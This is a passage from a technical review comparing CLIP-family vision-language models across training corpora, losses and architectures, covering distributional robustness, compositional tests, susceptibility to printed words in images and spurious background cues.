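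Bird scores do not follow the same pattern. The ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, which also had no cap, scored 61.2% on birds, about ten percentage points more than the uncapped MetaCLIP model. LAION's filter might have helped by removing photographs that did not match their captions well.

### The same rule on DataComp's pool

Xu and colleagues ran the released models on the 38 tasks of DataComp, the benchmark that varies only the training data, and the models' averages were close.

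| Model | OpenAI's corpus | LAION-400M | MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 53.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 61.4 | 59.7 | 62.2 |

Models trained on LAION-400M score higher overall than those trained on OpenAI's corpus at the two smaller model sizes, and lower at the largest. The overall differences are all below three points, far smaller than those on cars, birds or ImageNet-A, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

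Xu's team also applied their selection rule to DataComp's unfiltered pool of 12.8 billion pairs, selecting a billion with a cap of 60,000. A ViT-L/14 trained on these pairs scored about the same on ImageNet as one trained on the team's own 400 million pairs (76.7% against 76.2%). It scored higher on textures (67.5% against 62.0%) and lower on aircraft (31.6% against 40.4%). The starting pool therefore seems to affect which categories a model recognises well even when the selection rule is similar, although the higher cap and larger corpus could have contributed.

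The team was disappointed by the overall quality of a corpus that was more than twice as large, and suspects the cause is how DataComp collected its links. DataComp kept only image addresses that begin with "http", which would have excluded pictures from the many well-made websites that use addresses relative to the page.

### Separating the images from the captions and the loss

The comparisons above changed a corpus's images and captions together. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues separated the two in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* to find out why CLIP loses less accuracy than earlier models when the test pictures change. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a second set of test photographs collected in much the same way, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

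More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the researchers measured what they call effective robustness,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test. The function β gives the typical accuracy on the changed test for ImageNet-trained models with the same acc₁. If such models usually score 63% on ImageNetV2 when they score 75% on ImageNet, a model that also scores 75% on ImageNet but 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

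The five possible causes were the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, learning from captions, written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier research had ruled out size, since training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

To test the effect of captions, Fang's team used 463,622 ImageNet training images that they had matched with the original Flickr text. They trained one model on the images and text with CLIP's method, and another with the same image encoder on the images and their category labels. Both had about the same effective robustness as ordinary ImageNet models, and much less than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness. So learning from captions did not make the model more robust when the images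 stayed the same.

The next experiment used 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs from the public YFCC collection. A CLIP model trained on them scored 37.9% on ImageNet and was more robust than models of similar accuracy trained on ImageNet. The researchers then trained a model that made almost no use of language. It first learned to match altered copies of the same photograph, without any text, and then trained as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose text named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, with effective robustness similar to the CLIP model's. Over a hundred variations in prompts did not produce this robustness, and several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet pictures gave little or none.

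The experiments are strong evidence that the variety of training images matters most for this kind of robustness. They are also consistent with the LAION-2B result, in which a model trained on a different corpus matched OpenAI's on ImageNet but scored 17 points lower on ImageNet-A. They provide less evidence about the sigmoid loss, because the test of contrastive losses used methods that compare images with other images, and none of the experiments compared softmax with sigmoid.

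Captions did have a large effect on accuracy. The model trained on the 463,622 pictures with their original titles, tags and descriptions scored 31.5% on ImageNet. When Fang's team replaced all that text with short templates such as "a photo of a [category name]", keeping the pictures and the loss the same, the score rose to 50.5%. The templates named only the categories being tested, whereas the original text gave the model many other things to match. This made the categories easier to learn but did not improve effective robustness.

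### One ranking of corpora across two training methods

A ranking of corpora might hold only for the training method or scale used in the test. In LAION's own results, for instance, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M was slightly better on ImageNet after 13 billion examples than one trained on LAION-2B (63.2% against 62.5%). After 34 billion examples, the LAION-2B model was ahead (66.5% against 64.1%).

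*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares corpora by fitting scaling curves. The researchers trained models of many sizes, for many durations, on three public corpora of 1.4 billion pairs each: DataComp-1.4B, DFN-1.4B and Re-LAION-1.4B, a newer LAION set. They used both CLIP's training method and MaMMUT's, which combines the contrastive loss with a captioning task. They held back some of the results to check that the fitted curves could predict them.

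Of the three corpora, DFN-1.4B, which was selected by a network trained to filter data, gave the best results across classification, retrieval and segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to each object). Because the corpora are the same size, the ranking must reflect which image-text pairs they contain. MaMMUT improved faster with scale than CLIP on all three.

This differs from the comparison between OpenAI's corpus and LAION, in which each was better for one kind of task. A well-chosen corpus can apparently improve both classification and retrieval, as MetaCLIP also did relative to LAION at ViT-L/14. The 2025 study ranks corpora by overall performance on each type of task, so it doesn't show whether DFN's advantage is larger for birds than for cars. It also doesn't cover the sigmoid loss.

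### Pictures that differ in one detail

A model can pass a category test by recognising the main object. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested smaller details. They generated 80 realistic scenes and altered one thing at a time, such as the colour of a tin or what a person is doing, to make 1,776 pairs of pictures. The pictures in a pair differ in 8% of their pixels on average, and their captions differ only in the altered detail.

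A model passes on a pair if both correct picture-caption combinations score higher than both incorrect ones. These invented similarity scores show how demanding this test is.

| | "a red metal tin" | "a blue metal tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture with the red tin | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Picture with the blue tin | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The colour of the tin affects the scores, since the lead of "red" over "blue" falls from 0.03 to 0.01. But "red" still scores higher for both pictures, so the model fails.

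Four unrelated random scores would pass one time in six, or 16.7%. All 22 models that Delisle and Perona tested scored below that, with a maximum of 13.9%. They interpret very low scores on some edits as a systematic preference for the wrong answer. The example suggests that one caption might instead score higher whichever picture it accompanies. Their analysis of an older test found this pattern in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. When choosing between "on" and "under", the model was right for 92.2% of pictures where "on" was correct and 22.3% of those where "under" was correct.

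Four of the models have a ViT-B/16 image encoder and were trained with the softmax loss, but on different corpora. The table also gives their results on ColorSwap, an earlier test with the same pass rule, which measures whether models can match colours to objects.

| Corpus | CompoSET | ColorSwap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's corpus | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| LAION-400M | 8.4% | 15.3% |
| LAION-2B | 7.8% | 19.3% |
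| DFN-2B | 8.4% | 22.0% |

Models trained on the three public corpora all scored higher than OpenAI's on both tests, and their 95% confidence intervals for CompoSET do not overlap with OpenAI's. Changing from OpenAI's corpus to LAION-400M raised the CompoSET score by 3.6 points, while moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 among OpenAI's own models raised it by only 0.6 points. SigLIP's ViT-B/16 scored higher still, at 10.2%, but it differs from OpenAI's models in both corpus and loss.

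Delisle and Perona do not break down the scores of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by type of edit, so the closest available comparison is between three ViT-H/14 models, one trained on LAION-2B, one on DFN-5B and one on the corpus of MetaCLIP 2, a later worldwide version of MetaCLIP. Different developers trained the models, so they may differ in more than their corpus.

| Edit | LAION-2B | DFN-5B | MetaCLIP 2 |
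|---|---|---|---|
| Change a colour | 28.8% | 35.1% | 27.2% |
| Change an action | 26.1% | 33.3% | 31.4% |
| Change an object | 14.2% | 16.5% | 18.2% |
| Change a material | 8.3% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Change a pose | 4.5% | 12.8% | 4.5% |
| Change a number of objects | 2.3% | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Swap the colours of two objects | 1.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Change a position | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models' scores differ most on poses, actions and colours, by about seven or eight points each. The difference is clearest for poses, where DFN's score is nearly three times either of the others. Every model failed on every position pair. The intervals for single edits are wide, and the pairs come from only 80 scenes, so small differences in the table may not be real.

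DreamLIP, a ViT-B/16 trained on only 30 million images, matched colours to objects far better than the other 21 models. It passed on 18.6% of colour swaps, while none of the others exceeded 5.8%. It also passed on 52.4% of single colour changes, compared with 29.9% for the LAION-2B ViT-B/16. Its developers had used a multimodal language model to write a detailed new caption for each training image. We would expect this result if models neglect details that captions leave out. But DreamLIP's training also treated several short pieces of each caption as separate matches for the image, so the better captions may not explain all of the improvement.

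## Words printed inside images

Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover or the brand on a box. A model can match such a picture to its caption by reading the words, without recognising anything else. CLIP models learn to do this, so a word written in an image can change the category they assign to it.

In the best-known example, from 2021, OpenAI researchers taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP assigned higher confidence to this answer than to its answer for the apple alone. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* (2021) attributes such errors to individual neurons. In one CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder, the same neuron responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Writing a thing's name in a picture can therefore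 move the image vector in much the same direction as showing the thing.

Words can also outweigh colours. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test with colour words written in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. In 87 of 90 pictures, CLIP's image vector was closer to the text vector for the written word than to the one for the ink colour. But the word is the main subject of these pictures, so the test doesn't show what happens when a word appears beside an unrelated object.

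### Captions that repeat the printed words

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, looked for the source of this reading ability in LAION-2B. They ran a text-recognition program on almost 2 billion of the dataset's images and compared the words it found with the captions. About 54.6% of the images contained text, and 33.4% contained at least one word from their caption. On average, 15.4% of a caption's words appeared in its image. The figure rose to 30.5% when near-matches were counted to allow for the program's misspellings.

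LAION's CLIP filter may have increased these shares. Lin's team tested this by painting over the text in LAION images and scoring them again with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Average image-caption similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over same-shaped areas in random places lowered it only to 0.326, so about 0.03 of the drop came from losing the words. So a pair that would have scored 0.26 without its printed words could have passed LAION's threshold of 0.28 with them.

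The team tested only pairs that had already passed the filter, so the experiment doesn't show how many of them depended on printed words to pass. A comparison with CC12M, whose developers selected pairs by rules without CLIP, gives some indication. In CC12M, 37.1% of images contained text, and on average 6.2% of a caption's words appeared in the image. The filter could explain the higher figures for LAION, but the two datasets also differ in their other selection rules.

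Lin's team tested how such captions affect what a model learns by training small models with the same settings on different selections of 3 million LAION-2B pairs. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of the ViT-B models. Models with a ResNet image encoder showed the same pattern.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 13.1% |
| No text in the images | 16.2% |
| Text in every image | 5.2% |
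| Text in every image, but none of it in the captions | 13.2% |
| Text in every image, including at least 30% of the caption's words | 2.9% |
| Text in every image, including all of the caption's words | 1.3% |

The models learned much less about objects when the captions repeated the text in the images, but the text did little harm when the captions described something else. Models trained only on images with text were also better at matching a picture of a word on a blank background to that word.

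The team also trained a model on 107 million LAION pairs after removing every image in which the program had detected text. Its average similarity between a picture of a word and the word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.368 for a LAION-2B model. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from DataComp's pool scored 0.338, which suggests that models can learn to read without training data filtered by CLIP. The smaller gaps mean little because similarities are not comparable across checkpoints.

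### Handwritten notes beside real objects

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a written word overrides an object, which none of the experiments above did. It used 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. The team also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered in the colour of the note, so any difference between a model's results on the two versions must come from the writing or the small change that hid it.

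In one test, 99 models had to choose between the name of the object in an image and the word written on a note in the same image. Guessing would give 50%, so a score below that means the model chose the written word more often than the object. The writing lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average.

The full results include the nine models that the previous section used to compare OpenAI's corpus, LAION-400M and MetaCLIP. All nine scored between 96% and 99% with the writing covered. The table shows their accuracy with the writing visible.

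| Model | OpenAI's corpus | LAION-400M | MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.8% | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.7% | 68.9% | 58.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 40.1% | 66.8% | 57.7% |

At the two larger sizes, OpenAI's models chose the written word for about 60% of the photographs, and LAION's for about a third. Written words are far more salient for OpenAI's models, at least when they compete with an object. The training data is the most likely cause, since both sets of models use the same loss and architecture.

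These results also complicate the explanation based on CLIP filtering. MetaCLIP's corpus did not go through a CLIP filter, yet the ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 trained on it were more easily misled than those trained on LAION. OpenAI's corpus may contain even more captions that repeat printed words, but outsiders cannot check this.

Lin's measurements ranked OpenAI's and LAION's models in the opposite order, with LAION's matching pictures of words to those words more strongly. Apart from the problem of comparing similarities, the two tests measure different things because Lin's pictures contained only a word, while Westerhoff's also contained an object. A model might read the word well and still give the object more weight.

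### Filtering and training length

Westerhoff's team describes ViT-B models trained on LAION as highly susceptible to words printed in images, based on a comparison of ViT-B/16 models trained on different corpora. The table shows part of that comparison and adds the number of examples each model processed, taken from the checkpoint names or the LAION training runs.

| Corpus | Examples seen | Accuracy with the writing visible |
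|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions related to ImageNet categories | 1 billion | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 88.7% |
| DataComp, smaller version | 1 billion | 80.1% |
| CommonPool, filter modelled on LAION's | 1 billion | 79.2% |
| CommonPool, highest CLIP scores | 1 billion | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 69.2% |
| LAION-400M | 13 billion | 69.0% |
| DataComp-1B | 13 billion | 68.4% |

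The LAION models are susceptible only compared with the CommonPool models, which were trained much less. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored about 29 points lower than either LAION model.

Writing in an image can mislead a model only after the model has trained long enough to read it. Writing had almost no effect on a ViT-B/32 trained on only 128 million examples from DataComp, which scored 89.8% with the writing covered and 90.6% with it visible. Another ViT-B/32, trained on 13 billion examples from a larger DataComp corpus, scored 98.9% with the writing covered and 79.3% with it visible. More training can also increase the effect in models that can already read. With the writing visible, two ViT-g/14 models trained on LAION-2B scored 69.3% after 12 billion examples and 61.9% after 34 billion, though the second also used larger batches.

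Among the models with equal training, filtering the data by CLIP score lowered the accuracy of the ViT-B/16 from 88.7% to 71.2%. For ViT-L/14 models that had each processed 13 billion examples from a larger pool, the same kind of filter lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 57.6%. Westerhoff and colleagues note that the filter for the ViT-B/16 corpus used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which is itself easily misled by writing, and suggest that the ViT-B/16 acquired this weakness through the filtering.

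The filter modelled on LAION's had a less consistent effect. It lowered the ViT-B/16's score by 9.5 points but left the ViT-L/14 at 74.9%, level with the unfiltered model. LAION had scored English captions with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which is less easily misled by printed words than OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The effect of a CLIP filter may therefore depend on how strongly the filtering model responds to printed words, but these comparisons didn't test that separately.

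### Why the SigLIP comparison does not isolate the loss

Westerhoff's team also reports average accuracy by model family, again with the writing visible. OpenAI's four CLIP vision transformers averaged 43.63%. Among models listed under the training set LAION-COCO-NLLB, two CLIP models averaged 69.04% and two SigLIP models averaged 75.80%. Because the listed training set is the same, the last two averages look like a matched comparison of the softmax and sigmoid losses.

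But these models inherited their image encoders from earlier models. In *NLLB-CLIP*, Visheratin (2023) set out to build an image-search model for 201 languages on a budget of $1,000. He combined existing image encoders with the text encoder of NLLB, a translation model, and trained the combined model on 106,246 images with translated captions. He got the best results by keeping the image encoder frozen and training only the text encoder and the projection layers, which convert both encoders' outputs into vectors of the same length.

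The base CLIP version uses the image encoder from OpenAI's ViT-B/32, according to its model card on Hugging Face. The large version uses the one from LAION's ViT-H/14, according to *nllb clip large* on Hugging Face. The SigLIP version takes its image encoder from SigLIP, according to Visheratin's model card, so that encoder had already been trained on WebLI. The two families therefore differ in the data their image encoders were first trained on as well as in the loss. The base versions also differ in patch size and resolution.

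The two pairs have very different results, which the averages don't show. The table's last column gives the score of the complete model that the image encoder came from.

| NLLB model | Source of the image encoder | Accuracy with NLLB text encoder | Accuracy of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | OpenAI's ViT-B/32 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| SigLIP, base | SigLIP ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | 77.7% | 84.2% |
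| CLIP, large | LAION-2B's ViT-H/14 | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| SigLIP, large | A SigLIP model | 73.9% | – |

The base models score almost the same, so nearly all of SigLIP's advantage comes from the large pair. The base pair's original models differed by 23 points, but that gap almost disappeared when both received the new text encoder and training. If Visheratin froze the image encoders in these versions too, the change must have come from the text encoder and projection layers. How strongly a written word affects the result therefore seems to depend on more than the image encoder, although the new training barely changed the score of LAION's ViT-H/14.

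Google's released SigLIP models scored between 81.0% and 89.7%, making them more resistant to writing than any of OpenAI's or LAION's. This could be due to WebLI, the sigmoid loss or something else in their training. Differences within the SigLIP family suggest that the data matters. At ViT-B/16 and 256 pixels, the ordinary model scored 81.0% and the multilingual one 89.7%, although both used the sigmoid loss. The notes are all in English, and the multilingual model may have been trained less on English words. It may also differ in other ways, such as its tokeniser. The 99 models don't include a matched comparison of the two losses.

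### Patch size and resolution

Smaller patches and higher resolution could make writing easier for a model to read. Among six models trained on LAION-2B, Westerhoff's team found that those with smaller patches were generally more susceptible to writing in images. The six also differ in size and training length, so comparing ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16 is a better test. Reducing the patch width from 32 to 16 pixels lowered accuracy by 5.5 points for LAION-2B, 10.9 for DataComp-1B, 18.3 for MetaCLIP and 21.1 for OpenAI's corpus, but raised it by 5.4 points for LAION-400M.

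Patch size therefore often matters, more for some training datasets than for others. It cannot explain the gap between OpenAI's and LAION's models at ViT-B/16 or ViT-L/14, because both use the same patch size within each architecture.

Resolution has a smaller and less consistent effect. Raising it from 224 to 336 pixels lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 40.1% to 33.9%, but raising it from 224 to 512 pixels increased the accuracy of SigLIP's ViT-B/16 from 81.4% to 85.7%. Higher resolution can make both the writing and the object clearer.

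### Attention heads that carry text

Another explanation concerns the components that bring information about printed words into the image vector. A vision transformer has many attention heads that each gather information from selected patches. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the class token, the vector that becomes the image vector, after every layer of five OpenCLIP models. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, while information about words added to the picture appeared abruptly in the second half. By the last layer, the classifiers could identify the added word more than 99% of the time.

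The researchers then measured how much of each head's attention fell on added text. Starting with the heads that attended most to this text, they blocked individual heads from contributing to the class token. They kept a change only if it improved object recognition in pictures with misleading words, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one point. The table gives results on 100 ImageNet categories, where "before" means the unaltered model.

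| Model | Heads switched off | With misleading words, before | With misleading words, after | Ordinary pictures, before | Ordinary pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

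Switching off these few heads recovered 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost because of the words. Blurring the words in the pictures recovered 79% to 90%, so the words must also affect accuracy through other parts of the model. The altered models became worse at reading. The ViT-B's accuracy at choosing the word in a picture from a short list fell from 55.5% to 25.0%.

Two later studies from the University of Virginia found text-reading heads by other methods. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested random directions in each head's output to find those that depended on patches with text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) broke each head's output into separate concepts. Concepts for objects responded to pictures that looked alike,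 while concepts for text responded to pictures that shared little except similar printed words. Reducing the influence of the text heads improved object recognition by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and lowered it by at most 1% on ordinary pictures.

Printed words affect the image vector through these heads, but training determines what each head does, so the data are still part of the explanation. Hufe and colleagues found a hint of this in two medical models. The one trained on X-rays encoded added words more clearly than the one trained on skin lesions, perhaps because X-rays often carry printed markers such as "R". Their method can't show whether the sigmoid loss produces fewer text-reading heads, because it relies on the class token, which released SigLIP models lack.

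Chat systems such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors, so printed words can reach the language model even if they no longer affect the class token. Westerhoff's team trained a version of LLaVA with a different image encoder in place of OpenAI's. OpenAI's encoder came from a model that scored 33.9% on the photographs with notes, and the replacement came from one that scored 74.8%. The new version of LLaVA did no better on those photographs than the original.

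## Backgrounds and accompanying objects

The background of an image can mislead a model, just as written words can. Most photographs of polar bears also show snow, so a model may learn to score "polar bear" highly whenever it detects snow. Researchers call a feature like this, which often occurs with a category but doesn't define it, a spurious cue. Snow helps the model recognize polar bears in typical pictures but causes errors when the bear is standing on grass.

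### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a spurious cue, because most pictures show an object with its usual surroundings. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, reveals that reliance. In two of the eight UrbanCars groups, the background and the accompanying object both suggest the wrong class, as when a sedan appears in a country scene next to a cow.

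In the UrbanCars training set, the accompanying object fits the type of car 95% of the time, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026). *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures scored 98.5% on pictures with the same mix of combinations. Its accuracy was about 8 points lower when only the background conflicted with the car, 10 points lower when only the object did, and 61 points lower when both did. On the worst group it scored 20.0%.

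CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP models classify UrbanCars pictures zero-shot, without using the dataset's training set. If a cow in the picture makes them more likely to predict "pickup", they learned the connection from their own web data.

The test set has 1,000 pictures. Nearly all the individual scores that Sarridis and colleagues report are multiples of 0.8%, which fits 125 pictures per group. With so few pictures, a model whose true accuracy on a group is 50% could score from about 41% to 59% by chance.

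In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model decides whether a person's hair is blonde. The only spurious cue is gender, because few of the blonde people in the collection are men. Hair colour and gender divide the photographs into four groups, and models usually do worst on blonde men.

### The audit of 194 models

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published the largest comparison of this kind, covering 194 models and 24 corpora. They used Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and range from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

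| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Corpus size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models did better on ImageNet but not on the worst-performing UrbanCars group. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on pictures where the background and accompanying object both fitted the car, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Corpus size correlated about equally with accuracy in the two cases (0.53 and 0.54). Sarridis's team suggests that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context fits.

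The near-zero correlation for model size depends partly on the prompts. When the researchers switched to the 80 ImageNet templates, the correlation for model size rose to 0.19, which is statistically significant for 194 models, and the correlation for corpus size rose to 0.49.

The correlation with corpus size partly reflects models trained on very small corpora, which perform poorly overall. Models trained on 13 million CommonPool pairs averaged 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst UrbanCars group. Among large corpora, the effect of size is less consistent. The UrbanCars mean rises only from 60.3% for LAION-400M to 62.2% for LAION-2B, and it falls from 62.0% to 60.8% between the CommonPool sets of about 1 billion and 12.8 billion pairs. Models with larger corpora have often trained for longer too, and the audit didn't separate the effects of corpus size and training length.

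The next table gives average scores for some of the corpora. The last column shows how much the UrbanCars scores varied between models trained on the same corpus.

| Corpus | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group | Spread on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% | ±5.0 |
| DFN-5B | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% | ±10.1 |
| WebLI | 75.9% | 84.7% | 63.2% | ±17.8 |
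| DFN-2B | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% | ±10.8 |
| LAION-2B | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% | ±16.2 |
| DataComp-1B | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% | ±9.2 |
| "CommonCrawl-2.5B" | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% | ±18.7 |
| OpenAI's corpus | 65.2% | 70.6% | 48.7% | ±15.6 |

The UrbanCars means by model family were 67.9% for SigLIP, 60.1% for SigLIP 2 and 53.3% for CLIP (including the LAION models).

### The 25-point gain from curation

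Sarridis's team concludes that curating the training data can raise worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. This figure is the difference between DFNDR-2B (78.7%) and "CommonCrawl-2.5B" (54.1%), which the team describes as unfiltered.

But "CommonCrawl-2.5B" appears to be the 2.5-billion-pair version of MetaCLIP's curated corpus. A copy of OpenCLIP's model list on Hugging Face links the tag "metaclip_fullcc" to a file of MetaCLIP weights with "fullcc2.5b" in its name. The Hugging Face model card for *metaclip-h14-fullcc2.5b* describes a model of this kind as MetaCLIP applied to 2.5 billion data points from Common Crawl. Xu's team selected those pairs with its query list and a cap.

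Unlike ordinary CLIP models, the DFNDR-2B models also learned partly by imitating other trained models, called teachers, a method known as distillation. A model card on Hugging Face shows that DFNDR-2B is the training set of MobileCLIP2, a family of small, fast models. *MobileCLIP2*, the paper on that family, describes the data as "reinforced", which means that the teachers added information to it. The 25-point gap is therefore between models trained on two curated datasets, only one of which included information from teachers.

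DFN-2B, which a filtering network selected, better isolates the effect of filtering. Its models averaged 62.8%, almost the same as those trained on LAION-2B. The 16-point gap between DFN-2B and DFNDR-2B could come from the teachers or from MobileCLIP2's different architecture. Models trained on CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs, which the audit also counts as unfiltered, averaged 60.8%, only two points less than DFN-2B's. These averages mix models of many sizes, so they can't rule out a benefit from filtering, but they don't support a gain of 25 points.

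### Why the gap between SigLIP and CLIP does not measure the loss

SigLIP's mean on UrbanCars is 14.6 points higher than CLIP's. The audit can't show whether the sigmoid loss is responsible, because the models trained with that loss seem to be the same ones trained on WebLI. Averaging the 30 SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and NLLB-SigLIP models gives exactly the audit's WebLI means on all three tests.

The CLIP family also contains many weak models. Its mean ImageNet accuracy is 62.0%, with a spread of 23 points, while SigLIP's is 79.7%, with a spread of 3. Comparing models of similar size removes much of this difference. The table shows accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group. The SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models take 256-pixel images, and their ViT-L uses 16-pixel patches instead of 14-pixel ones.

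| Training data | Loss | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's corpus | Softmax | 29.6% | 51.2% | – | – |
| LAION-400M | Softmax | 52.0% | 66.4% | – | – |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | Softmax | 54.4% | 71.2% | – | – |
| LAION-2B | Softmax | 66.0% | 67.2% | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs | Softmax | 69.2% | 70.8% | 48.0% | 26.8% |
| DFN-5B | Softmax | – | – | – | 84.8% |
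| WebLI (SigLIP) | Sigmoid | – | 61.6% | 36.8% | – |
| WebLI (SigLIP 2) | Sigmoid, with added tasks | 79.2% | 82.4% | 34.4% | – |

At ViT-B/16, SigLIP scored lower than every softmax model in the table except OpenAI's. At ViT-L, it scored 36 points lower than the LAION-2B model. SigLIP's high average comes largely from a larger version, SO400M, whose scores include 80.0%, 81.6% and 86.4%. Models trained on WebLI range from 34.4% to 86.4% even though they share a data source and a loss, so a model's corpus and loss aren't enough to predict its result on this test.

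The training corpus still seems to matter for smaller models. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 scored 15 to 25 points lower than the LAION-400M and MetaCLIP models of the same size, which used the same loss and about the same number of pairs.

SigLIP's lead is more consistent on CelebA. Its ViT-B/16 scored 86.6% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for training on LAION-2B and 72.2% for training on OpenAI's corpus. But models trained with softmax loss on DFN-5B averaged 86.2%, so a high score doesn't require the sigmoid loss. SigLIP's training data, WebLI, could explain its lead as well as the loss does.

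### How the labels affect UrbanCars scores

Some of the differences between model sizes are hard to explain by backgrounds alone. Among the LAION-2B models, the score falls from 72.8% for ViT-L to 48.8% for ViT-H, then rises to 70.0% and 78.4% for two even larger models. These changes are too large to be chance variation in 125 pictures.

The choice of labels may be part of the reason. Sarridis's team described urban cars as compact, sports or sedan cars and country cars as trucks, jeeps or pickups. If a checkpoint's text vectors for the urban types score slightly higher on every picture than those for the country types, it will misclassify many country cars whatever surrounds them, and its worst-group accuracy will be low even if it ignores the background. Such a preference can't explain everything, because model size affected results differently on pictures with fitting cues and pictures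 with conflicting cues, though both contain the same types of car.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) instead used the car names from Stanford Cars as labels and counted each name as urban or country. With these labels, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 87.2% on the worst group, higher than the score of any of the 194 models in the audit. Whether OpenAI's models look unusually weak or strong therefore depends on the labels used.

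Rubinstein's team also used a segmentation program to find each object, cropped the picture around it and replaced everything else with grey. The worst-group score rose to 95.2% when they chose the object without using the correct answer. So the surroundings had caused some of the remaining errors, although cropping also made the car larger.

### CounterAnimal

UrbanCars images are composites, and few photographs of cars look like them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used real photographs of animals instead. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, then discarded the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points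 between backgrounds.

For each kind of animal, photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy formed the "easy" group, and those with the background that gave the lowest formed the "hard" group. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal in 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The ViT-B/32 recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

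Wang's team then tested other models, offering all 1,000 ImageNet categories as labels.

| Corpus | ViT-B/16, easy | ViT-B/16, hard | Drop in points | ViT-L/14, easy | ViT-L/14, hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's corpus | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
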